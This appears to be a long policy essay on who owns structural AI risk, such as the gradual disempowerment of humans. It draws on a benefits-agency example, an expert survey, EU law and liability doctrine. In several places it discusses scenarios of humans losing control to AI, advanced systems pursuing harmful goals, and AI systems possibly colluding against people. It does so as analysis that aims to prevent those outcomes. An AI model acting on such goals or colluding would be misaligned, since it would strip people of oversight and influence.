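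The team placed each country in a tier from S (the highest) to D on each of 22 indicators, which were built from 130 yes-or-no questions. It describes countries in tiers S and A as having relatively stable arrangements. For example, one indicator covers how well a government organises and oversees its own use of AI. Tier A requires a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for government departments, and at least one further element, such as a public register of the AI systems they use. Tier S requires dedicated funding, published inspections, and evidence that the government acted on the inspectors' recommendations.

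Governments did best at setting standards and monitoring risk signals, with 16 of the 24 in the top two tiers on each. On eight other indicators, fewer than 30% reached those tiers.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Controls on deployment, such as approval or the power to suspend a system | 5 of 24 |
| Governance of data, supply chains and open models | 5 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
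| Registers, audits and detection of unusual behaviour | 6 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter |
| Organisation, funding and oversight of government's own AI work | 7 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Cross-border certification, disputes and enforcement | Under 30% |

The indicator on responsibility measures whether a country has set obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, whether it has given regulators responsibilities, and whether officials have acted on these obligations and responsibilities. About three-quarters of the countries lack such stable arrangements. The low score on government's own use of AI is also relevant to the benefits agency, because a state that doesn't inspect its own systems is unlikely to notice that a review team is gone.

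The assessment covers structural risk in less detail. The team treats "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" as one of five areas, and expects these risks to build up through changes in jobs, education and daily habits rather than in a single incident. It considers the current harm limited and recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment. But the three indicators it links to this area concern responsibility, public participation, and training and shared resources. A country could reach the top tier on all three without collecting any data on how dependent its institutions have become on AI, so the scores probably make governments look better prepared for slow harm than they are.

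The scores may also be too low. The team counted only rules that specifically address AI, which leaves out much of the administrative and employment law that might protect a claimant or a worker. It also recorded "No" whenever it found no evidence in public sources, though it warns that the arrangements may still exist. It chose the countries partly because information about them was available, gave them no overall scores, and says that the results don't extend to other countries. The report's writers come mainly from Chinese institutions, and China is among the countries they assessed. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all of which are subject to some of the rules assessed.

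Some public bodies already measure slow effects. A Bank of Korea study cited by the World Internet Conference found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, or 94%, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, but it found this worrying pattern in administrative records that no AI developer holds.

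Experiments can do more to establish causes. In a study of nearly 1,000 high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them answers did better during practice, but after losing access they scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had never used AI tools. A government that still had experienced caseworkers could run a similar trial with them without needing a developer's permission.

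### Whether national parliaments can do it alone

Even for a well-staffed government, much of the problem may lie outside its borders. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make this argument about African states in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* They distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers existing harms such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers concentration of power, weaker democratic accountability and the possibility that advanced systems pursue harmful goals. They think domestic regulation can handle part of proximate safety, but that structural safety "cannot be effectively governed from national parliaments or presidential palaces alone".

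Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, together with national AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union. Every government presented AI as a means of development. When governments discussed risks, they concentrated on proximate ones, and almost none paid sustained attention to power concentration or technological dependence. Public statements were sometimes less cautious than written policy. Iluobe and Selvan rated the attention to safety as medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its public statements.

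Some of the reasons would apply to any government. Disinformation and breaches of privacy have identifiable victims, who complain, and regulators already know how to handle these cases. Dependence and concentration of power are diffuse and uncertain, so even a government that worries about them may not know what to put in a bill. Iluobe and Selvan also point to poverty, since governments of countries short of electricity and hospitals have urgent uses for their money. They don't think poverty fully explains the gap, because dependence on foreign technology is already building up. They add that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize.

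Their evidence covers governments' public statements, which may differ from what officials do, and they left out some material because of language. It is good evidence of neglect but can't show that national action would fail. The argument that it would fail rests on who makes the technology. By the estimate they cite, Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Zambia's parliament, for example, has little influence over how a Californian company trains its models.

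But the argument is stronger for some structural risks than for others. Zambia can't slow a race between American and Chinese developers, but it could require its own agencies to keep staff who can decide a claim, avoid relying on a single supplier, and record how often officials overrule an AI system. Such rules depend more on money and skill than on a treaty. Iluobe and Selvan's word "alone" allows for this, and their warning about lock-in makes it more urgent, since changing suppliers is harder once a country has built its institutions around one.

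### Governments that need their citizens less

A harder objection to giving governments full responsibility is that they have their own interests. They compete with other states, want the strongest AI industry, and use AI to save money. In the benefits case, the legislature might have protected human review but cut it instead. Lawmakers also tend to exempt the state. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

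The objection is stronger if Kulveit and colleagues are right that states will look after people less once they no longer need people's work, taxes and obedience. A government in that position would be poorly suited to guard against the loss of human influence, because it would gain from that loss.

A state's need for its citizens' labour is not the only thing that keeps it accountable to them. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, largely because those people vote and others expect to grow old. Norway became rich from oil without becoming a dictatorship, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. But voting and democratic institutions depend on officials, judges and soldiers who can refuse an improper order, and AI could replace many of them too.

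*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts much of this argument, including that states would have less reason to put citizens first once citizens' labour had no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. It disputes whether everybody, including that small group, would lose power if developers had solved alignment.

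The notes argue that a few dozen people would control the leading states and companies. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming catastrophe and would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. It is hard to see why they would keep competing until they had all lost control. People would also still own the capital that earns the income and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The notes put scenarios in which every human loses power even though alignment is solved at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess with no calculation behind it.

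If the reply is right, the worst outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* is less likely, but the reply gives much less reason to think governments can safely be responsible for the risk. Most people would still lose their influence, and those who kept it would include the officials in charge of preventing that loss. The proposed tax on AI earnings would work only if the government wanted to share the proceeds. The problem would also still be structural because, according to the notes, elites could gain this power by letting markets and culture take their course, without seizing it.

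The notes also suggest that people can leave most of the work until later, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it and better AI will help them respond. This is reasonable for problems that stay reversible. It is less convincing for an agency that needs many years to train an experienced adjudicator, and least convincing for political influence, because citizens who wait may have less power to demand a remedy. The notes then make as strong a case as possible for the opposing view, describing a world of about 20 frontier developers in several rival blocs, where people prefer AI systems that play down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. They describe this case as more convincing than expected.

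## Whether structural risk was left with no owner

Developers leave most structural risk out of their safety frameworks, and most laws on frontier AI concern sudden catastrophes. Several parties might still each own part of the risk. But a simplified version of the benefits case shows how a harm can have no owner even when everyone involved tells the truth.

### Three developers and one threshold

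Suppose developers A, B and C each supply AI assistants to 30% of a country's benefits agencies, and caseworkers decide every claim at the other 10%. Every agency handles the same number of claims. The assistants come with human review switched off and agencies keep that setting, so 90% of claims are decided without human review. The appeals system works until more than half of all claims go unreviewed, then collapses because too few people still know how to judge an appeal.

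If A alone turns review on by default, 60% of cases stay unreviewed and appeals still collapse. The same is true of B and C, so each can truthfully say that it could not have prevented the harm on its own. If any two of them turn review on, the unreviewed share falls to 30% and appeals survive. If A instead had 70% of the agencies, and B and C had 10% each, A could prevent the collapse alone, but B and C could not, even together.

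| Developers that turn review on | Unreviewed cases, shares of 30, 30 and 30 | Unreviewed cases, shares of 70, 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| A and B | 30% | 10% |
| B and C | 30% | 70% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

A review setting is a safety control, so under Google DeepMind's single-actor test the collapse is structural when the three developers have equal shares, because changing any one setting would not have prevented it. It is not structural when A has 70%, because changing A's setting alone would have been enough. The products and the claimants' losses are the same in both cases. In this example, a developer can prevent the collapse alone if it supplies at least 40% of agencies, the difference between 90% and 50%. A more concentrated market therefore makes the harm less structural by this test, although it leaves agencies more dependent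 on one supplier.

A's power in the concentrated market also depends on keeping its customers. If some of them dislike the new default and move to B or C, the unreviewed share rises again. Appeals survive if A loses no more than 30 of its 70 points. So the difficulty of switching suppliers, which is part of why people fear dependence, also lets A reduce the harm.

With equal shares, "we could not have prevented it" is a weaker excuse than it first appears. It is true of one developer only while the other two do nothing. Once A turns review on, either B or C can prevent the collapse by doing the same. The excuse also relies on hindsight. Suppose A thinks that B and C will each turn review on with probability q, independently. A's choice decides the outcome if exactly one of them does, which has probability 2q(1 − q). That probability is 50% if q is one half, and still 18% if q is one tenth.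 A developer that does nothing because it expects the others to do nothing is relying partly on its own guess about them.

Some harms also have no threshold. Suppose that reviewers would correct 1,000 wrong refusals a year for each 10% of cases they cover. A's default would then leave 3,000 people a year with a wrong decision, whatever B and C do. The collapse of the appeals system may be structural, but these refusals are an ordinary consequence of A's product and its customers' choices. A developer that called the whole situation structural would be denying responsibility for the refusals as well as the collapse.

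### Harms that people do together

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a closely related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued that officials are still personally responsible for what they contribute, and he was sceptical of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same anyway. B and C would be making that excuse if they pointed to each other.

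The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a starker case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, since the other would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither person did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He identified the people who do the harm as the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

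When A supplies 70% of agencies, that smallest group is A alone. When A, B and C have equal shares, any two of them fit the description. Parfit's rule then implies that at least two developers did the harm together, but doesn't identify which two. The fairest reading is probably that all three share responsibility, since nothing distinguishes them.

Unlike Parfit's gunmen, the developers may not know the combined effect of what they are doing. A knows its own default but may not know its rivals' defaults, how many agencies have changed the setting, or how close the appeals system is to failing. Only somebody with figures from all three developers would see the threshold coming. All three can be to blame afterward, but unless somebody has the job of adding up their figures, nobody will measure the combined risk, even if each developer measures its own product conscientiously.

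### Who said in 2025 that nobody owned it

*Gradual Disempowerment* described the danger in January 2025, and Google DeepMind's plan left it out of scope in April. Commentators could have objected that nobody was now responsible for it, but most of the commentary examined here was about something else.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the plan in issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He listed structural risks among the four classes of risk that Google DeepMind "tackles", and credited the paper with a detailed set of interventions, such as dangerous-capability tests for misuse, and transparency and oversight techniques for misalignment. He didn't mention that the plan set structural risks aside, so his readers could have thought the company was dealing with them.

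Clark spent much of his commentary on how strange it is for a company to warn about its own product. He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper on the car "as an adversary", warning that its cars might one day choose to run over crowds. A paper from a carmaker on traffic jams would seem much less strange, because no single car causes a jam and nobody expects Ford to prevent one. Many cities have a transport authority that counts the traffic, adjusts the lights and answers to voters when congestion gets bad. These authorities haven't solved congestion, but they show that someone can be responsible for a structural harm long before anyone has solved it.

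Much of the 2025 argument was about the lack of a solution. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz divided the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, people have to keep control of the future even though AI outperforms them in essentially every domain. Google DeepMind's plan is almost entirely about Phase 1. Mowshowitz agreed with Kulveit and colleagues that such technical plans are necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that he knew of no good proposed solution for Phase 2, and he didn't say who should find one.

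Mowshowitz's objections to the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggest why nobody had volunteered to own structural risk. He supports taxing AI revenue, but asks how a tax authority would identify it once most people earn their living by following an AI's directions. Requiring human oversight does little if the overseers know they will lose their jobs for slowing things down. Cultural norms against excessive autonomy apply only to people, who have strong incentives to break them. Measurement doesn't settle how to respond to a bad result. He also thinks it would be much harder to stop people from deploying AI than to pause its development, because every firm and country would have a reason to cheat. If he is right, an owner would need powers that no existing body has, and any institution that accepted the job would probably fail.

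Mowshowitz offers a fallback. If developers solve alignment first, people could ask an aligned AI that is smarter than they are how to avoid disempowerment. He wouldn't want this as the main plan, and he warns that people may take irreversible steps before they can ask. It would also leave the risk without an owner until alignment is solved. Even then, good advice might not be enough. If A, B and C each had an honest and brilliant AI adviser, each adviser could correctly report that turning review on alone would lose customers and fail to save the appeals system. The advisers could also propose an agreement, but at least two developers would have to accept it and keep to it.

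Mowshowitz quotes a different objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, doubted that systems in China and America would cooperate much, and thought that lasting "checks and balances" were far more likely. Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't depend on collusion. The benefits example supports him, because appeals collapse there when developers fail to coordinate, and no one is conspiring against claimants, which makes it much harder to say who should stop.

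Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control, which is a harder question to dismiss. If nobody steered the economy or the culture before AI, the lack of an owner is not new. Mowshowitz accepts that no single body was ever in charge. But he argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that governments and firms broke down if they strayed too far from what people would tolerate. On that account, structural risk didn't lose an owner in 2025, and for most of history it hadn't needed one.

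In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says the risk could be very important but that it is unclear what would help. It therefore mainly recommends research, in universities, think tanks or non-profit institutes, with jobs in AI governance to follow once researchers better understand the threats and possible remedies. It names four organisations where people might do relevant research, none of them a frontier developer or a public authority: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities.

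80,000 Hours also summarises the paper's remedies, including progressive taxes on AI revenue, rules on human oversight, stronger democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but it doesn't say which institutions should carry them out. Its readers are looking for places where they can be useful, so its short list of such places is at least a hint that few institutions had taken on the work. But it labels the profile exploratory and also directs readers to a wider job board.

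None of these three commentaries contains an explicit claim that structural risk had no owner. Clark gave the opposite impression, and the other two only imply a gap. The strongest statement is one Mowshowitz quotes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but a government could accept responsibility without having a plan. It is fair to infer from what developers and legislators left out that the risk had no owner, but critics in 2025 raised the question less directly than that.

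### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about responsibility in three survey rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how others had answered, along with their anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. This procedure, called the Delphi method, is meant to remove disagreements that rest on misunderstanding and leave the real ones visible.

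The experts rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

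The survey's respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts to reduce them, five risks remained above 10%, including two that are largely structural: power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics, the survey's name for the AI race, fell below 10%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
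|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | More than 10% | 12% |

The race and power centralisation start at similar levels, but the panel apparently expects modest measures to do more about the race. One expert thought developers could ease the race fairly simply by forming a mutual insurance company, which they would own together and use to police each other, but was less certain about rivalry between countries. Another called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The difference may also be partly noise, because different experts rated each risk and the 95% intervals for business as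 usual are wide, at 12.0% to 21.6% for the race and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic" vague on purpose, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

An outcome can count as a catastrophe in this survey without resembling gradual disempowerment. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 would together lose $100 billion in a year without work. That would reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole were flourishing. The 11% figure for inequality may therefore include outcomes that are painful but ordinary.

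The survey probably underrates slow harms in other ways. It looks only five years ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster at each level of severity than a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns. One expert who chose the loss of human agency expected it to be "highly neglected" over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. This expert came closer than the published commentaries to saying that nobody is responsible for the risk.

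The panel rated responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI decisions received 2 or 3, although the panel rated them and AI users the most vulnerable, usually at 4 or 5. The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data comparatively low on responsibility and among the least vulnerable.

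The ratings for groups in the middle are less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one part of the paper and as moderate to high for many risks in another. They also rate deployers as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. The experts agreed least about middling ratings. Their agreement that developers are highly responsible was strongest for system safety and malicious use, neither of which is mainly structural.

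In their written comments, the experts disagreed about who was responsible for structural harms. On job losses, one argued that solar-panel makers should not be held responsible for unemployed coal miners. By the same reasoning, a call centre operator that replaces its staff with a chatbot owes them something, but the chatbot's developer does not. On overreliance, another thought developers had primary responsibility "in some sense", but noted that the firms that buy their models can ignore even effective safeguards and often have reasons to. On the loss of human agency, one raised the developers' rating from 4 to 5 because developers set the objectives and limits that determine how much autonomy people keep. Another considered the user primarily responsible.

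These experts could all be right, because each was describing a different part of the same process. In the benefits example, the developer chose the default, the agency kept it, and the claimant had no say in either decision. The solar-panel comparison is weakest where the developer controls more than the sale. Unlike a panel maker, which doesn't decide how a mine treats its workers, a developer decides whether its assistant ships with human review switched off.

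Another comment, about fraud, questions whether governments own risks in the same sense. The expert rated them minimally responsible, arguing that calling a regulator responsible for AI risks is like calling a judge responsible for crimes. The regulator's job is to make the right party answer for the harm, which works when there is a right party. In the example with equal shares, a judge would face three defendants who could each prove that appeals would have collapsed even without them. To prevent the collapse, a government would have to act before any harm occurred, with a rule that covered all three.

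### Why the researchers look beyond safety teams

Saeri and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with the ratings of their panel, which gave developers 4 or 5 for nearly everything. They say risks such as power centralisation persist because of economies of scale in computing, the self-reinforcing advantages of having the best models, and the way commercial and political power strengthen each other. They argue that safeguards inside a model can't resolve any of this, and that it falls to competition policy, labour protections and governance "rather than developer safety teams". Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for leaving structural risk out of its plan.

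Distinguishing the company from its safety team resolves part of the conflict. The panel rated the developer as a whole, including the executives and product managers who decide what a model costs, who may buy it, which settings it ships with and what the company asks of legislators. The safety team may have no say in these decisions. One expert argued that firms which lobby against regulation should carry far more responsibility for failures of governance than they otherwise would.

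The rest of the conflict may come from the rating itself, which combines obligation, capability and causal influence in one score. A developer in an industry-wide race might deserve 5 for causal influence, 5 for obligation and 2 for capability, since it can't end the race alone. A developer with a dangerous model might deserve 2 for causal influence so far, and 5 for both obligation and capability. Both average 4, but the first developer needs somebody to coordinate it with its rivals, while the second only needs an instruction to act. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics refers to competition between AI developers, so a high score for that risk may partly reflect who is racing.

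Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the rating doesn't show who "would be pivotal if they did act". When A, B and C have equal shares, none of them would be pivotal. The survey is good evidence that experts don't accept a developer's claim that structural risk is not its responsibility, but much weaker evidence that either developers or governments could reduce such a risk by themselves. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

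The panel was mostly assigning duties to other people. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is recorded, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, together about 9%. Nearly half worked at universities. That isn't a reason to dismiss the panel's view, and outsiders may judge more fairly than a company that would have to pay for the safeguards. But people inside a benefits agency or a developer would know more about what either can do. Some experts also put themselves forward, which may have drawn in people who were already worried, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

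### How two owners can become none

Saeri and colleagues think that having two parties with high ratings may or may not be better than having none. Several responsible parties can provide defence in depth, in which one catches what another misses. But their shared responsibility can also become an accountability sink, a term they take from Dan Davies's 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*.

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose developers fail to control a risk one year in five, and so do governments. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same year only one year in 25. If the same pressure causes both failures, both can fail as often as one year in five, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

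Saeri and colleagues worry about this kind of common cause. The race gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions and to press governments for weaker rules or offer self-regulation instead. It can also put pressure on governments directly. One expert noted that a change in the political climate can redirect a public institute's priorities, citing the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two parties the panel considered most responsible for addressing the risk might therefore weaken at the same time, when the risk is greatest.

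Saeri and colleagues prefer to keep primary responsibility with developers and governments, and to let deployers, infrastructure providers and users add further layers. They concede that their data can't show how to hold any of these parties to account. They point to industries such as aviation and medicines, where the public is also the most vulnerable and has little control. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low public tolerance for risk put pressure on the people who can prevent harm. For AI, they consider such mechanisms "nascent or absent".

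Liability doesn't suit a harm like the collapse of the appeals system, but a standard requiring review to be on by default would be easier to enforce. A, B and C could each comply without waiting for the others, and an inspector could check each product separately. Nobody would need to prove who caused the collapse. Somebody would still have to know that half was the dangerous level, and notice if agencies were switching review off again.

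## Ways to divide responsibility between developers and governments

A rule that every assistant must ship with review switched on would cover only one setting in one kind of product. Responsibility for the wider risk also includes deciding how much harm is acceptable and who pays to prevent it. Governments, courts and companies have proposed or tried several ways to divide these responsibilities, mostly for other problems, and each approach would treat the benefits agency differently.

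### Responsibility that follows control

The World Internet Conference, in the November 2026 report that compared 24 governments, proposes matching responsibility to actual control. An actor's share would depend on how much it controls the model, an AI agent's permissions and the application people use. It would also depend on what the actor can find out and whether it can respond to a problem.

Speakers at the conference's summit in Wuzhen that month offered more concrete versions. Xu (2026), in *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* ("From agents to robots"), reports a proposal by Cui Li, an executive at the telecoms company ZTE, to make device makers responsible for the security of devices and user information, model providers for training data and what their models do, and network operators for trustworthy connections. China National Radio (2026) describes a company representative's simpler rule that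 responsibility should follow authorisation. Under this rule, if a user lets an agent shop for them and the agent uses a platform's service, each party is responsible for its own part of the process.

Engineers can make control easier to trace. Zhang Wu of Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, described to Xu a system in which an agent never holds the user's account credentials. A gateway checks each action against the task, period and amount the user approved, and the system keeps records for audits. A benefits agency with similar records could show who let the assistant refuse claims without review, and when.

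Under this arrangement, the developer would be responsible for the assistant's errors and its default setting. The agency would be responsible for its own staffing and for keeping that setting, and the legislature for the budget. Under the condition about information, if only the developer can see that reviewers approve refusals within seconds, the agency can't fairly be held responsible for their inattention until the developer tells it.

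Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, pointed out in a *Science and Technology Daily* report (2026) that it is difficult to say who is responsible for what agents do because they learn, change their behaviour and may call on other agents. Xu also found that companies had not yet agreed on how to split responsibility when a task crosses several platforms.

Better records might solve that problem, but they would not help when the harm comes from the developers' combined effect. If three developers have equal shares of the market, no one is responsible for the collapse of the appeals system, even when each step leading to it can be traced to someone. On a simple reading, the principle could also let a developer reduce its responsibility by no longer recording how long reviewers take. It would work better if it counted the information an actor could easily have collected.

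### Mandatory assessment under the Digital Services Act

The EU already makes some private companies examine their effects on society. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 tells them to assess four groups of "systemic risks":

- the spread of illegal content
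- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental wellbeing

The company need not intend the harm, and the harm need not come from a single incident. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. The table lists the steps, with a hypothetical equivalent for a developer that sells assistants to benefits agencies.

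| Step | What the Act requires of a platform | Equivalent for a benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identify (Article 34) | Look for systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Look for loss of skill and weaker appeals every year, and before allowing refusals without review |
| Analyse (Article 34) | Examine how recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect each risk | Examine how defaults, prices, permissions and sales promises affect how agencies use the assistant |
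| Reduce (Article 35) | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and consider their effect on fundamental rights | Turn review on by default, record reasons, and show managers how often reviewers overrule the assistant |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pay an independent auditor every year | The same |
| Publish (Article 42) | Publish the assessment, the measures and the audit, with some confidential parts removed | The same |

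The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The largest platforms also pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them.

The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and they had to complete their assessments by late August. The companies did not publish the reports until late 2024, after the first audits. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of non-profits, reviewed them in March 2025. It found that companies wrote much more about harmful content posted by users than about their own design choices, and gave little data showing that their remedies worked. An AI developer could easily do the same by describing how people misuse its assistant and saying little about the assistant's default behavior.

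In the first audits, auditors often relied on benchmarks that the companies had helped to define, because the Act doesn't say how far a measure must reduce a risk to count as effective. The companies also choose their auditors. The auditors did find breaches of individual articles, but in some cases they declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating.

Enforcement has been fastest against new features. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case on 22 April because it suspected TikTok had skipped the risk assessment required before such a launch and feared the rewards were addictive. TikTok suspended the programme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The case ended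 without a finding that TikTok had broken the law, and the Commission secured the withdrawal without having to prove that anybody had become addicted. A duty to assess risks before launch lets a regulator act while the harm is still uncertain, as it would need to do with structural risk.

The Commission took much longer over features that people already used every day. It opened its case on TikTok's main app in February 2024 and two years later reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations might harm users. In July 2025 it made a preliminary finding against the online marketplace Temu, whose assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own site. The Act's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising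 archive and poor access to data for researchers. It is easier to check whether a company has met those duties than whether it has dealt adequately with a risk to society.

The Act's greatest limitation as a model for structural AI risk is that each company assesses its own service. Developers A, B and C could each truthfully report a share of unreviewed claims well below the level at which appeals fail. The regulator would see the danger only if it added the three figures, which it could do only if the companies had counted in the same way.

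### Liability and insurance

A government can also let injured people sue for compensation and rely on that threat to make companies careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what practice was reasonable, even if few companies followed it. The paper cites a 1932 ruling that held a tugboat owner at fault for lost cargo because the boat had sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo.

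The same comparison might apply to the benefits agency. Suppose reviewing a refusal costs $20, and one refusal in 50 is a mistake that the review would catch and that would otherwise cost the claimant $3,000. Skipping the review saves $20 but costs claimants $60 on average. A court could call that unreasonable even if every agency in the country did it. Liability therefore weakens one of the main excuses available in a race, that competitors behave the same way.

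The woman who lost her home care can appeal without showing what caused the agency's mistake, but to win damages from the developer she would normally first have to show that its product probably caused her loss. Suppose the agency wrongly refused 10 of every 100 eligible people when caseworkers decided, and refuses 15 now that the assistant decides alone. The change caused 5 of the 15 wrong refusals. Nobody can tell which 5, so each claimant can show only a 33% chance that the change harmed her, and in an ordinary civil case each would lose. If wrong refusals had risen to 25 in 100, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 people could win, including the 10 whom caseworkers would have refused anyway.

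Courts could award each claimant a third of her loss instead. American courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy to recover from manufacturers according to market share, because they couldn't prove which company had made the pills. With developers A, B and C, the shares would be easy to calculate. But the women in *Sindell* could show that the drug had injured them, whereas the woman in the benefits case can't show that the refusal was wrong, because nobody at the agency remembers how to check.

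The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Claims are simpler for courts to handle when the victim and defendant are easy to identify. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, covering personal rights, driverless cars and copyright, according to China National Radio.

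*Catastrophic Liability* is mainly about sudden disasters, and its closest comparison is nuclear power. Nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Kierans and colleagues infer that AI companies should remain clearly responsible for what happens downstream, even when others misuse their systems. By analogy, a developer that knew its customers tend to abandon review might share the blame for the results. The comparison is loose, because a developer doesn't control an agency's staffing the way a nuclear operator controls its site.

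The nuclear industry also shows how insurance can act as private regulation. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how well operators manage risk, not just whether they meet the legal minimum. Before offering cover, an insurer could likewise ask a benefits agency for proof that its reviewers still catch mistakes.

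Insurance is much riskier when the insured agencies all depend on one supplier. Suppose an insurer covers 50 agencies, each with a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs $10 million. The insurer's expected bill is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five agencies fail in the same year is below one in a thousand. If all 50 use the same AI assistant and fail together, the expected bill is the same, but each year there is a 2% chance of a $500 million bill. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, charge more or refuse to cover the risk.

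The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims should get some money quickly, but they or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap. A cap for AI would be even harder to set, since insurers have little experience from which to estimate the losses caused by an appeals system that stops working, and no single claimant suffers all of them.

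### Shared measurement

Measurement might work better if developers supplied figures on use and a public body combined them, set a threshold and published the result. For benefits assistants, each developer could report every month how many claims its product decided without a person and how often reviewers overruled it. The public body would also need to test how well reviewers spot errors. Inspectors could plant a few wrong recommendations in reviewers' queues and count how many the reviewers catch. If an agency reviews 80% of claims but its reviewers catch only a quarter of the planted errors, it is effectively checking 20%. Inspectors would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before a real claimant lost money.

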